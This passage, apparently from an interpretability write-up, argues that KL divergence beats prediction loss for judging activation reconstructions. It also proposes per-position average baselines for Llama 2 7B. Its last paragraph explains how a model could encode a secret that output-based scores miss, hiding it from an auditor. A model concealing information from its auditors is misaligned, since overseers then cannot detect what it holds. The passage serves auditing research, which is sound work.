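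KL divergence from the original model's output distribution is a better test of whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour than prediction loss, which depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next. Suppose the model gives that word a probability of 0.5 and two alternatives 0.4 and 0.1. A reconstruction that swaps the probabilities of the two alternatives leaves the loss unchanged, although the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

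Neither measure removes the problem of shared directions. In a model like Llama 2 7B, a reconstruction that restored only the massive values could recover a great deal of performance while containing almost no information about the text. A fairer baseline is the average activation for each kind of position, with first tokens averaged separately. The score would then count only what a tool's reconstruction adds to these averages.

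A bigger problem is that output scores miss information that the model encodes but doesn't use on the test texts. If a model encodes a secret that doesn't affect its answers to ordinary questions, a reconstruction can omit the secret and still get a perfect output score, even though the omission might matter to an auditor. Adding prompts on which the secret would change the answer can reveal the loss, but only if the auditor has some idea of what to ask. Squared error does count the missing component, though it may be a tiny part of the total.
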